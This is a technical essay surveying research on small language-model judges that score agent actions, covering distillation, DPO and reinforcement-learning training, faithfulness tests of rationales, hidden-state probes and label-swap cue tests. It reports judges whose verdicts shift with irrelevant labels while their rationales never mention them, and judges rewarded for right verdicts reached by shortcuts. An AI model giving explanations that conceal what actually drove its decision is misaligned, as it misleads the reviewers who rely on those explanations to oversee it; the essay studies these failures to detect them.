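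Counterexamples in the training data penalize a shortcut, but they put only weak pressure on the student to learn the task itself. Suppose the data contain 1,000 actions that begin with "take" and the teacher approved 900 of them. A student that relies on that word alone will give "Yes" a probability of 0.9 each time, for an average verdict loss of 0.33. A student that had learned the task could get close to zero. But if the same reply contains 30 rationale tokens, the shortcut adds no more to the total loss than making each of those tokens about 1% less probable would.

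### Training verdicts and rationales as separate tasks

One way to keep the verdict from being swamped is to give it a loss of its own. Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, trained small models on two tasks at once, predicting a label and writing a rationale, with a weight λ between them:

$$\text{loss} = \text{loss}_{\text{label}} + \lambda \cdot \text{loss}_{\text{rationale}}$$

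A prefix on the input determines whether the student produces the label or the rationale. If each loss is an average over its own tokens, a λ of 1 gives the label and rationale losses equal weight, however long the rationale is.

The teacher was PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. The four datasets covered whether one sentence follows from another (e-SNLI and ANLI), common-sense questions (CQA) and arithmetic problems (SVAMP). None of these are judging tasks, but the student still had to produce a short answer and a reason for it, as a judge does. The table gives the accuracy of a student with 220 million parameters.

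| Training | e-SNLI | ANLI | CQA | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 88.4 | 43.6 | 62.2 | 62.6 |
| Rationale and label as one text | 88.9 | 43.5 | 61.4 | 63.0 |
| Rationale and label as separate tasks | 89.5 | 49.6 | 63.3 | 65.5 |

Training a model to reproduce the rationale and label as one text was little better than training it without rationales, and slightly worse on two of the four datasets. Training it to produce the rationale and label as separate tasks gave the best accuracy on all four. With Prometheus, however, training on one long text worked better than training on scores alone, so the best arrangement probably depends on the model and the task.

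Separate tasks would also reduce the computation a judge needs. It could give bare verdicts on hundreds of thousands of actions and write rationales only for the few hundred that a person will read. But the verdict and the rationale would then come from separate runs, and the rationale could not have influenced the verdict because it would be written afterward. Both runs use the same parameters, so the rationale would probably support the verdict, but it could support the opposite one.

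Hsieh and colleagues used rationales to get better labels and left the effect of rationale quality to future work. They did find that rationales from a weaker teacher, with 20 billion parameters, gave a gain of 4.6 points on ANLI, compared with 6.0 from PaLM's, but only 0.4 points on SVAMP, compared with 2.9. On some tasks, then, weaker rationales can improve a student's verdicts almost as much as good ones.

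### Selecting rationales by their verdicts

When researchers know the right verdicts for some examples, they can use those verdicts to select the student's training examples. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, did this with questions with known answers, such as olympiad-style mathematics problems. They paired a correct response with an incorrect one from the same model and had a teacher compare the two in writing. If the teacher chose the correct response, they used its written comparison as an example for the student to copy.

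Keeping only the teacher outputs with correct verdicts removes the wrong verdicts but only some of the poor reasoning. Suppose a teacher compares 100 pairs. It reasons soundly and chooses correctly on 70 of them. On the other 30 it reasons poorly but still chooses correctly half the time by luck. The filter keeps 85 outputs, and 15 of those (18%) contain poor reasoning. Asking the teacher again until it gets every verdict right would replace the 15 discarded outputs mostly with more lucky guesses.

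The discarded outputs can also be useful. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the student learns from pairs that consist of a better output *y*⁺ and a worse one *y*⁻ for the same input:

$$\text{loss} = -\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{f_{\theta}(y^{+}\mid x)}{f_{0}(y^{+}\mid x)} - \ln\frac{f_{\theta}(y^{-}\mid x)}{f_{0}(y^{-}\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here *f*₀ is the student before this stage of training, β sets how strongly the loss reacts to a given change, and σ(*u*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᵘ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the better output becomes more probable relative to the worse one. If both outputs open with the same sentence, it cancels out, so training concentrates on their differences. This is an advantage over copying, which gives stock phrases as much weight as any other text.

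Singh and colleagues sorted outputs into better and worse by their verdicts alone, so a careful comparison that ended in the wrong verdict would count as worse than a careless one that guessed right. Ranking outputs by the quality of their reasoning would require a trustworthy judge of rationales, which is much harder to find than an answer key.

### Rewarding only the verdict

Reinforcement learning goes further and drops the teacher's text. The student writes its own reasoning *r* and verdict *v*, and training adjusts it to earn a higher average reward:

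$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(r,v)\sim f_{\theta}(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(v, v^{*})\big]$$

In the simplest case, the reward *R* is 1 if the verdict matches the trusted verdict *v*\* and 0 otherwise. *R* does not depend on the reasoning itself, so training makes a line of reasoning more or less common based only on whether the verdicts that follow it match *v*\*.

*JudgeLRM* (2025) describes a judge that reasons step by step about two answers, scores each from 1 to 10, and is rewarded for the outcome. *J1* (2025) presents judges with 8 and 70 billion parameters and adds a reward for consistency, because the order of the answers often affects which one a judge favours. The paper reports that these judges outperform judges distilled from large reasoning models.

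The judges in *RM-R1* (2025) write their own rubric before they compare the answers. On a benchmark of chat, mathematics, code and safety, the 7-billion-parameter judge scored 70.2 when it started from an ordinary Qwen model and 72.4 when it started from a Qwen model that had already learned to reason by distillation from DeepSeek. With 14 billion parameters, the scores were 76.1 and 81.5. At the smaller size, starting from the distilled model raised the mathematics score from 67.0 to 83.9 but lowered the safety score from 92.6 to 85.3. An 8-billion-parameter judge that returns only a score reached 70.1, so at this size writing out the reasoning brought a modest gain at best.

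These judges at least don't imitate explanations of another model's decisions. If checking the log tends to produce right verdicts, training will make it more common. But as with agents, a reward for the final verdict gives the same credit to every sentence before a right verdict. The judge that relied on the label "Under 100 Characters" chose the better advertisement, so it would have received the full reward without counting the characters.

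*Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains an 8-billion-parameter judge to write code, run it, and revise its reasoning based on the result. One version is trained by reinforcement learning alone, and another also uses a small amount of distilled data. The paper reports that the judge beats 32-billion-parameter reasoning judges on one benchmark and reaches 96% of Claude Opus 4's performance at ranking several answers on another. A reviewer could rerun code that measures the length of an advertisement, but it is harder to write a program that settles whether the agent needed to take the candle.

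Most of this work is about judging answers to questions. According to *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (2026), judges that reason before assigning a reward have not been studied enough for agents, where existing methods mostly give each step only a number.

### Newer answers and unfamiliar questions

A student model can copy its teacher closely on familiar material but lack the teacher's general ability. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (2024) found that fine-tuned judges did very well on test data similar to their training data but could not replace GPT-4 in general. They had also lost the ability to follow general instructions, so the study could not include them in a test that asked judges to reflect on their own outputs. A reviewer who asks such a judge "Which observation shows that the drawer is empty?" may not get a usable reply.

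A judge trained on a few broad criteria can generalize poorly. As a comparison in the first Prometheus paper, Kim and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model on only the 12 broad criteria of FLASK. It did better than Prometheus on other FLASK questions (0.52 against 0.47) but worse on Vicuna Bench (0.31 against 0.47). On a separate test of human preferences it was right 67% of the time, compared with 74% for the same model without any judge training. The feedback wouldn't make this weakness obvious, since a judge can still write like an evaluator when its verdicts are unreliable.

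Singh and colleagues measured how a judge's accuracy changes when it evaluates answers from better models than those it learned from. They divided nine models into a weak group, which solved 17% to 26% of the mathematics problems, and a strong group, which solved 42% to 50%. They trained judges on answers from one group and tested them on both groups' answers to problems the judges had not seen. The table shows the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, for their two judges with 8 billion parameters.

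| Judge | Training recipe | Change from weak to strong models' answers | Gain on strong answers from training on them instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Copying filtered outputs | −4.1 | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DPO | −5.5 | 7.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Both | −3.2 | 4.0 |
| Ministral-8B | Copying filtered outputs | −4.0 | 2.0 |
| Ministral-8B | DPO | −1.6 | 4.3 |
| Ministral-8B | Both | −3.5 | 7.6 |

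Every judge trained on weak models' answers did worse at judging strong models' answers. Part of that drop may occur because strong models' mistakes are harder to spot, not because the training data is outdated. The last column separates the two effects by comparing judges on the same strong answers. For the Llama judge trained to copy filtered outputs, newer data recovered almost none of the loss, which suggests that the strong answers were harder to judge or that copying is a poor way to learn from the new data. For the judges trained with DPO, newer data made a large difference.

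The same two judges were also less accurate on new questions than on new answers to questions from their training data, by up to 6.4 points and in eleven of twelve comparisons. Copying usually gave the smallest drop, although it had also benefited least from newer answers.

Both changes occur when a judge is used to train a policy, because the policy improves and, in the 2024 method, also moves on to tasks the judge has not seen. The comparison isn't exact, because a policy changes gradually, while Singh and colleagues compared separate models. A policy is probably harder to judge because, unlike the stronger models in their experiment, it learns from the judge's mistaken approvals.

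Singh and colleagues measured only the accuracy of the verdicts, so it is unknown whether the rationales got worse at the same rate. If the rationales stayed as fluent and specific while the verdicts became less accurate, reviewers would have little warning of the decline.

Singh and colleagues took the DPO judges trained on weak models' answers and trained them further on strong models' answers. This closed about half of the Llama judge's 7.0-point disadvantage and all of the Ministral judge's 4.3-point disadvantage. On the weak models' older answers, both judges stayed within about a point of their earlier performance. But every such update needs new trusted verdicts, and the 2024 method collected none after adaptation began.

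## Does the rationale shape the verdict or follow it?

A language model writes from left to right, and each new token can depend only on the input and the tokens already written. Whether a rationale can influence a verdict therefore depends on which one the judge writes first. For an input *x*, a verdict *v* and a rationale *r*, the probability of the whole reply is one of these products:

$$\text{verdict first:}\quad p(v \mid x)\cdot p(r \mid x, v)$$

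$$\text{rationale first:}\quad p(r \mid x)\cdot p(v \mid x, r)$$

The 2024 language feedback model writes its verdict before its rationale *r*, so the probability of the verdict, *p*(*v* | *x*), does not depend on *r*. The judge outputs "Yes" before "The player correctly takes the candle", so that sentence cannot have influenced the verdict.

A rationale written after the verdict may still describe the decision correctly. Suppose the judge computes, while reading the input, that the task needs a candle and that the action picks one up, and this makes "Yes" probable. Those results are still available when it writes the rationale, so the rationale can report them. But a judge that reacted to the word "take" can write the same rationale, and the order of writing doesn't prevent this.

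For efficiency, Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) had their judge in *JudgeLM* score two answers before giving its reasons, so a user who needs only the scores can stop the model early. If a verdict takes one token and a rationale takes 30, stopping after the verdict avoids generating about 97% of the tokens.

Putting the rationale first lets it affect the verdict, but doesn't ensure that it will. Suppose a judge writes that the player takes a needed candle, and then gives "Yes" a probability of 0.97. An experimenter replaces the rationale with "The player takes a candle, but the drawer already holds both candles." If the probability of "Yes" falls to 0.10, the verdict depends heavily on the text. If it falls only to 0.95, the verdict was in effect fixed before the judge wrote anything. The two judges could give identical replies in normal use, so researchers have to alter the text to tell them apart.

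### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

Lanham, Chen and colleagues ran the best-known tests of this kind in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They had a chat assistant with 175 billion parameters, far larger than a small judge, reason step by step about multiple-choice questions. Its reasoning averaged about four sentences.

In the truncation test, the experimenters cut off the reasoning before the first sentence and after each one, and asked the assistant for an answer each time. In the corruption test, they had another model put a mistake into one sentence, then let the assistant continue from there and give an answer. One problem asked for 24% of 30%, which is 7.2%. After the other model changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the assistant calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

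The table shows roughly what share of answers changed, averaged over the points where the text was cut or corrupted, and the assistant's accuracy in percent.

| Questions | Changed by truncation | Changed by a mistake | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 | 71 |
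| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

On easy science questions, the assistant nearly always gave the same answer regardless of changes to its reasoning. Its answers depended heavily on the reasoning in algebra problems, which it could rarely solve without working them out. If judges behave similarly, a rationale for taking a candle in plain view probably has little effect on the verdict, while a rationale that works out whether an action shortens a long route may have more.

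On the logic questions, reasoning added only one point of accuracy, but cutting it changed about a quarter of the answers. Answers can therefore depend on reasoning that barely improves their accuracy.

Lanham and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with rows of dots to test whether extra computation alone helped the assistant. The dots did not improve accuracy. The researchers acknowledge limits to what the truncation and corruption tests can establish. An answer that depends on the reasoning can still have other, unstated causes, and reasoning written after the model has settled on an answer can still be faithful.

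### Are smaller models more faithful?

In the same study, smaller models often produced more faithful reasoning than larger ones. Faithfulness began to decline at 13 billion parameters, near the upper limit for a small judge. But *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) repeated the measurement on other models and found no common threshold. The decline began below 7 billion parameters in the Llama 2 family and at about 1 billion in the Pythia family.

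The same paper raises the more serious problem that the measure closely tracks accuracy. The measure treats reasoning as unfaithful if the model would have given the same answer without it, so a model that can answer correctly without reasoning will look unfaithful. A model that is merely unstable will look faithful. For example, if a judge guesses between two answers, about half of its verdicts will differ when its rationale is removed, although the rationale influenced none of them.

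Small judges' verdicts can vary from run to run, as the merged Prometheus 2 judge's did. A test that truncates the rationale of such a judge therefore needs a control in which the experimenter asks for the verdict again with the rationale unchanged. Verdict changes are evidence that the verdict depends on the rationale only if they are more frequent than in the control.

*Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) ran a newer version of these tests on LLaDA, a masked diffusion model. Such a model starts from a blank reply and fills in tokens over many steps, in no fixed order, so an experimenter can set any part of the reply in advance and let the model complete the rest. The task was to check whether factual claims were true.

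The researchers first forced a wrong verdict and let the model write the justification. In 44% of cases, the justification contradicted the forced verdict and supported the correct one. That contradiction would warn a reviewer that something was wrong with the verdict, but in the other 56% the reviewer would not have had this clear warning.

They then tested the opposite direction and found that the verdict depended strongly on the quality of the justification. Yet in normal use the model usually reached a verdict within the first few steps, before writing most of the justification. A verdict can evidently form early and still change in response to later text. It's unclear how far this applies to ordinary judges, which can't revise a verdict they have already written.

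### What a judge computes before it writes

Researchers can also study the verdict by examining the judge's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model reads text. They can train a probe, a simple classifier, to predict some label from these numbers without changing the model. If the probe succeeds, the hidden states contain information about the label.

In *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built such a method, called INSPECTOR. They had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model solve mathematics and science problems, and had the much larger DeepSeek-V3 score each solution from 1 to 5 for logic, factual accuracy, fluency and two other qualities. They then gave a small model the same evaluation prompt, recorded its hidden states, and trained probes to predict DeepSeek-V3's scores from those states, usually with fewer than 100 examples per score.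 For comparison, they had the small model write its own score.

The table gives F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 100. Each entry is the plain average of that model's 15 published results (five qualities for each of three sets of problems).

| Small model | High or low quality: written | High or low quality: probe | Score from 1 to 5: written | Score from 1 to 5: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 51.7 | 77.5 | 18.0 | 51.9 |
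| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 45.7 | 77.8 | 13.1 | 49.1 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 51.9 | 80.8 | 18.3 | 52.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 58.2 | 78.3 | 23.3 | 51.0 |

Random guessing would score about 50 on the high-or-low task and 20 on the five-point task, so the three smallest models' written scores were no better than guesses. But their hidden states contained enough information to predict DeepSeek-V3's scores fairly well. A small judge's written output can therefore poorly reflect the information it has computed. If a one-digit score loses so much of that information, there is little reason to expect a paragraph of explanation to convey it reliably.

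In one example from Li and colleagues, a 1.7-billion-parameter judge model evaluated a correct solution to a problem about two workers climbing ladders. Its scores were plausible, but its written justifications raised spurious concerns and exaggerated minor details. A single example can't show how often judges give reasonable scores with bad reasons.

Some of the probes' advantage comes from having learned from DeepSeek-V3's scores, while the models writing their own scores received no examples. Some of the tests were also very small. Li and colleagues balanced the data by discarding examples of the more common scores, which left only 17 test solutions for fluency on one set of problems.

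The probes also transferred badly. When Li and colleagues trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model's probes on one set of mathematics problems and tested them on another, the average F1 for classifying quality as high or low fell from about 80 to 46. They call the transferred results comparable to the originals, but the drop is too large for that. The same model's written verdicts averaged 52 on these problems, so they were a better guide than the probes on unfamiliar data.

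In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison by also fine-tuning the small models to write verdicts. Each judge decided whether an answer met one criterion of a rubric, and GPT-4o supplied the reference verdicts. The table shows agreement with GPT-4o for three sizes of Qwen3, measured by weighted accuracy on PointRubric, which covers general requests, and by F1 on the science questions. Both measures range from 0 to 1.

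| Data and size | Written verdict | Written verdict after fine-tuning | Probe on the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointRubric, 0.6 billion | 0.370 | 0.560 | 0.802 |
| PointRubric, 1.7 billion | 0.518 | 0.902 | 0.875 |
| PointRubric, 8 billion | 0.888 | 0.846 | 0.914 |
| Science, 0.6 billion | 0.413 | 0.607 | 0.793 |
| Science, 1.7 billion | 0.443 | 0.708 | 0.835 |
| Science, 8 billion | 0.609 | 0.642 | 0.864 |

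Fine-tuning improved the 1.7-billion-parameter model's written verdicts on PointRubric enough that they outperformed the probe. On the science questions, the probe still did better at every model size. Depending on the task, a distilled judge's written verdicts may therefore be a much better readout than INSPECTOR's results for untrained models suggest.

Xie and colleagues then used the 1.7-billion-parameter probe to train a policy that answers science questions. The policy scored 0.643 on the rubrics, compared with 0.594 for a policy trained on the written verdicts of an 8-billion-parameter judge. The larger judge also used 10.7 times as much judging time as the probe. Written output may therefore be unnecessary if the only aim is to train the policy. But the probe returns only a probability, so a reviewer has no explanation to check.

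### Information that a judge has but may not use

None of these results establish that the small judge used the information the probe found. A probe can pick up a fact about the candle that plays no part in the judge's "Yes". Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, separate three claims: that information is present in the hidden states, that changing the hidden states changes the verdict, and that the judge used the information to decide. They provide evidence for the first two and say they have not established the third.

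Mukherjee and Sitaram tested 50 judges on LLMBar, a set of answer pairs in which the better-looking answer is deliberately the worse one. The judges' verdicts agreed with the human labels only 45.6% of the time, worse than guessing, while probes on the same judges reached 84.6%. Some of that success came from superficial clues, since always choosing the shorter answer would have been right 79.9% of the time. After they removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probes still reached 68.6%. The study covers models from 0.36 to 405 billion parameters, so the averages don't describe small judges alone.

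The researchers also edited the hidden states of 41 judges while the judges were running. In a typical judge, such an edit could reverse the verdict from about 58% of the way through the layers, but a direct readout did not match the final verdict until about 91% of the way through. Much of the deciding therefore happens inside the network, before the verdict appears as a word.

Mukherjee and Sitaram found no advantage for probes on two benchmarks where the judge scored one answer at a time against a rubric. The other two studies also had judges evaluate single answers, but they found large advantages. The studies used different tasks and different ways of reading the judges' verdicts, and it isn't clear which difference explains the conflicting results. The conflict matters for feedback models because they usually judge one action at a time.

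INSPECTOR's probes predict the large model's score, so they don't show whether the small judge has settled on its own verdict before it starts to explain. Researchers could test this by training a probe to predict the judge's verdict using only hidden states from before the first word of the rationale. Even if the probe succeeded, the rationale might still be a necessary step between that early state and the verdict, so researchers would also need to alter the rationale and see whether the verdict changes.

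### Reasoning first makes small judges more accurate

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared small Qwen3 judges in thinking mode, where the judge writes out its reasoning before the verdict, and non-thinking mode, where it doesn't. The judges chose the better of two answers and saw each pair in both orders. The table gives their accuracy in percent with the same basic prompt.

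| Judge | Mode | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Non-thinking | 64.0 | 44.5 | 47.8 | 51.5 |
| 0.6 billion | Thinking | 83.0 | 46.6 | 48.1 | 70.3 |
| 1.7 billion | Non-thinking | 86.5 | 46.6 | 71.6 | 65.8 |
| 1.7 billion | Thinking | 93.0 | 60.1 | 71.7 | 86.9 |
| 4 billion | Non-thinking | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 |
| 4 billion | Thinking | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 |

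Thinking raised the average over the four categories by about 10 points at each model size, but the gains varied widely. The smallest judge improved a lot on ordinary chat and reasoning problems but stayed below 50% on hard chat and safety. On safety, the 4-billion-parameter judge scored higher with a rubric and no thinking (95.3%) than with thinking (87.7%). Thinking took 1.3 to 4.3 times as much computation.

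These gains are some evidence that the reasoning affects the verdict. The 4-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on reasoning problems rose by 19 points, so thinking must have changed at least about a fifth of its verdicts on those problems. But a gain in accuracy doesn't show that the written reasons are the ones that determined the verdict. A judge might improve because working through a calculation gives it the right result, while its explanations still omit its bias toward longer answers.

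The reasoning that a judge writes before its verdict may improve accuracy but run to hundreds of words, with false starts, and a developer may show reviewers only a short explanation that the judge writes afterward. The gain in accuracy doesn't show whether this short explanation is faithful to the longer reasoning.

### Training the student to follow its rationale

Ordinary distillation doesn't make the verdict depend on the rationale, so researchers have tried to add that dependence. *SCOTT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a method for distilling step-by-step reasoning into small models, does this through training.

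They first gave a teacher a question with its correct answer and had it write a rationale. To keep the rationale specific to that answer, they favoured words that became more probable when the answer was included in the teacher's input. They then had the teacher write a rationale for a wrong answer. The student was trained on both kinds of example to give whichever answer the rationale supported, even when that answer was wrong.

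For a judge, such a pair might consist of the same candle action with two different rationales:

- "The task needs a candle and the player takes one", followed by "Yes".
- "The drawer already holds both candles, so the player doesn't need this one", followed by "No".

Because the input is identical, a student that reacts only to the word "take" can't get both verdicts right. At best, it gives each a probability of 0.5, for an average verdict loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. A student that uses the rationale can bring the loss close to zero. This penalizes the shortcut much more than ordinary copying does.

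Wang, Wang and colleagues report that their student models answered about as accurately as students trained in other ways and gave more faithful rationales. Correcting a rationale was also more likely to improve the answer. That would help people who check a judge's work, because they could correct a false statement and run the judge again.

However, their tests used question answering, not judging. The method also trains only the link between the rationale and the verdict, so the word "take" could still determine both. A student trained this way will follow its rationale even when the rationale is false. If it wrongly states that the drawer is full, it is more likely to reject a useful action.

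### Collecting the evidence before the verdict

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, left the judge's training alone and changed the procedure. In their method, Proof-Before-Preference, a judge compares two summaries of a document in three steps:

1. It writes notes on the accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency of each summary, and supports every note with a quotation or an exact reference. It may not give a verdict yet.
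2. The notes are now locked, which means that the judge may not edit them. Using only these notes, it gives each summary a score from 0 to 5 on each criterion.
3. It adds up the scores, ranks the summaries or declares a tie, and writes a one-sentence justification that refers to the notes.

One study tested five judge models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 1,000 pairs of summaries. The same model had written both summaries in a pair as paraphrases of each other, so a tie was usually the right verdict. Two people checked 100 of the pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties.

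The judges never declared a tie when they gave a direct verdict with a brief explanation, although the prompt allowed ties. They declared ties in 71% to 84% of cases with a prompt that listed the four criteria, and in 82% to 94% with Proof-Before-Preference. Misleading labels on the summaries had much less effect on verdicts under Proof-Before-Preference.

A judge that always answered "Tie" would do even better on these pairs, though, and would be useless. Tapwal and colleagues don't report how often Proof-Before-Preference picks the better summary when one is better. Some of the ties may also come from the arithmetic, because a judge that gives mostly fours and fives will often give two summaries the same total, whatever is in the notes.

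Tapwal and colleagues say the criteria prompt makes the judge reason before it decides, but the version they print has the judge give its verdict before its explanation. The criteria prompt's weaker results may therefore reflect this order as well as the lack of locked notes.

The lock also doesn't fully restrict the judge to its notes. The printed prompt tells the judge to score from the notes alone but includes the document and both summaries, so the judge can still use the summaries when scoring. A stricter version would do the scoring in a separate session that contained only the notes. Even then, a judge that already favoured one summary could write notes that favoured it. Tapwal and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only summaries, gave no confidence intervals and did not measure the added cost.

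The notes could help a reviewer even if the lock is imperfect, because a quotation is easy to check. For the candle, a note might quote the line of the log in which the player opens the drawer and finds it empty. But the reviewer would also have to consider the parts of the log that the judge did not quote.

*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) tested a stricter separation between listing evidence and reaching a verdict, using claims with evidence both for and against them. Judges often called such claims supported or refuted even though the instructions allowed them to call the evidence conflicting. In the test, each judge first listed the evidence on both sides in a session with no mention of a verdict. It then decided in a new session, where it received the claim, the evidence and its own list.

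For the four judges, this corrected 24 of 44 such errors, 20 of 45, 30 of 72, and 14 of 32. In about half the cases or more, a judge that had just listed evidence on both sides still gave a one-sided verdict. The procedure also created new errors. In one count, it removed 17 unjustified one-sided verdicts but added 11 unjustified verdicts of "conflicting", because the judge had become more likely to call evidence conflicting whether or not it was.

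## Testing whether a stated reason is the real one

Neither the order in which a judge writes its reason and verdict nor the usual training methods guarantee that the stated reason is the one behind the verdict, so researchers test this by changing what the judge reads. In a cue test, they add information that should not matter, such as a label claiming that an expert chose the action. If the verdict changes when only the label changes, the label influenced it. They then check whether the rationale mentions the label. If it doesn't, the rationale leaves out something that helped determine the verdict, even if its other reasons are sensible.

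### Labels that change verdicts

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, ran cue tests on six general-purpose models. Each model chose the better of two texts and gave a brief reason. Each condition used 100 pairs of factual answers to questions from Reddit and 100 pairs of creative writing pieces.

After the two texts, the prompt included an invented one-sentence label for each. For example, the labels might say that the first text was written in 2025 and the second in 1950. Each judge saw every pair twice, with only the labels swapped the second time. The researchers turned off random sampling, so a changed verdict should be due to the labels.

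The verdict shift rate is described as the share of verdicts that change when the labels are swapped, but the published tables report how much more often the judge chose the first text when it had the favoured label. Suppose that swapping the labels changes 45 of 100 verdicts, 40 toward the text labelled as new and 5 toward the one labelled as old. The share of changed verdicts is 45%, but the published figure would be 40 minus 5, or 35 percentage points. The true share of changed verdicts is therefore at least as large as the published shift.

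The cue acknowledgment rate is the percentage of rationales that refer to the label. The table gives both measures for creative writing, with shifts in percentage points.

| Judge | New over old: shift | Mentioned | Educated over uneducated author: shift | Mentioned | Human over AI author: shift | Mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% | 16 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% | 19 | 3% | 7 | 0% |
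| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% | 25 | 0% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 31 | 0% | 35 | 6.5% | 45 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 14 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% | 11 | 0% |
| Qwen3, 235 billion | 29 | 5% | 74 | 13% | 25 | 0% |

The date labels changed at least 71 of Claude 3 Haiku's 100 verdicts, but none of its 200 rationales mentioned them, so a person reading the rationales could not have told that the dates mattered.

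On factual answers, Qwen3 mentioned the dates in 57% of its rationales and shifted by 32 points, while Gemma 3 mentioned them in 46% and shifted by 37. GPT-4o shifted by 30 points and Llama 3 by 37, but neither ever mentioned the dates. Preferring the newer answer may be reasonable here, since a scientific explanation from 1950 could be out of date, but the rationale should still give that as a reason.

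A mention doesn't establish that the label mattered, either. When the labels gave the authors' supposed ethnicity, Qwen3 mentioned them in 46% of its rationales for factual answers, although the shift was only 3 points. It mentioned a label with little net effect almost as often as one with a large effect. The acknowledgment rate also covers all rationales, so we can't tell whether the 57% that mentioned dates accompanied the verdicts that the dates had changed. A rate of zero is easier to interpret because it means that none of the rationales for changed verdicts mentioned the label.

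These judges gave their choice before their reason. A judge that reasons first might mention labels more often.

### Label tests on smaller models

Tapwal and colleagues tested smaller models. The five judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters that compared near-identical summaries did so under five conditions:

- Blind: the summaries have no labels.
- Truth: the labels state whether a language model or an older extraction program wrote each summary.
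- Flip: the same labels are the wrong way round.
- Placebo: a summary carries a credible-looking badge that conveys nothing about it.
- Reveal-After: the judge decides with the flipped labels, then receives the true ones and decides again.

In most of these experiments, one language model had written both summaries, so even the "true" labels marked a difference that did not exist.

When the judges gave a direct verdict with a brief explanation, they changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts after the reveal. With Proof-Before-Preference, which makes a judge collect evidence first, they changed 5% to 22%. It isn't clear how many of these changes the labels caused. A judge choosing between two nearly identical summaries might pick differently each time it runs, and only a control with unchanged labels could separate the two causes.

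The researchers also looked at cases in which the flipped labels left the verdict unchanged, and measured how far the explanation had moved from the one in the Blind condition. They turned each explanation into a vector and calculated:

$$\text{drift} = \frac{1 - \cos(e_{\text{Flip}},\, e_{\text{Blind}})}{2}$$

Tapwal and colleagues score the drift between two explanations from 0, when they are identical, to 1, when their vectors point in opposite directions. In one test they report drifts of about 0.75 to 0.81 and conclude that the judges substantially rewrote their explanations. But a drift of 0.75 means the vectors have a cosine of −0.5, which would be surprising for two paragraphs about the same summaries. When the researchers instead padded one summary with redundant text, the direct judges' drift was only 0.14 to 0.18. The higher figures may use a different scale and deserve little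 weight until someone reproduces them.

In the padding test, it is also unclear what counts as mentioning a cue. Tapwal and colleagues designed the test to catch judges that reward length but cite "detail" as the reason. A search for the word "length" would miss such a rationale, while a generous reader might accept "detail" as an admission. With the candle judge, a word search could count "The player correctly takes the candle" as an admission because it contains a form of "take", even though it doesn't give that word as the reason for the verdict.

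### Inserting words

Researchers can also edit the material being judged. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, inserted random adjectives and adverbs into common-sense problems and checked whether a model's answer changed. In one problem, an older man sweeps the ground while someone else enters a building, and the model must decide whether this means the man is outdoors. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model gave 99.8% probability to the answer that the text leaves this open. After the researchers changed "the building" to "the greyish building", it gave 93.8% to the answer that he must be outdoors. Its explanation mentioned the sweeping but not "greyish".

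One could score a model by the share of influential insertions that its explanations mention. But a model could get a perfect score by repeating its whole input every time, which would tell the reader nothing about which words mattered. Siegel and colleagues therefore also measure whether explanations mention influential words more often than other words. One of their measures is the correlation:

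$$\phi = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

Here *a* is the number of insertions that changed the answer and appeared in the explanation, and *b* is the number that changed the answer but did not appear. Of the insertions that left the answer unchanged, *c* appeared in the explanation and *d* did not. Suppose that 20 of 100 insertions change a judge's verdict, and that 12 of those 20 and 16 of the other 80 appear in its explanations. Then φ is about 0.36. If a model repeats its whole input, every insertion appears in the explanation, so *b*, *d* and the numerator are all zero.

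This kind of test needs many edits because most random insertions have no effect. On one of the three datasets, only 1.4% changed the 72-billion-parameter model's answer. The researchers used 20,000 insertions per dataset after keeping only the 5% of candidates that sounded most natural.

### Testing the candle judge

Experimenters can use random insertions to look for influences that the rationale leaves out. To test the reason it does give, they can change the fact it cites and see whether the verdict changes too.

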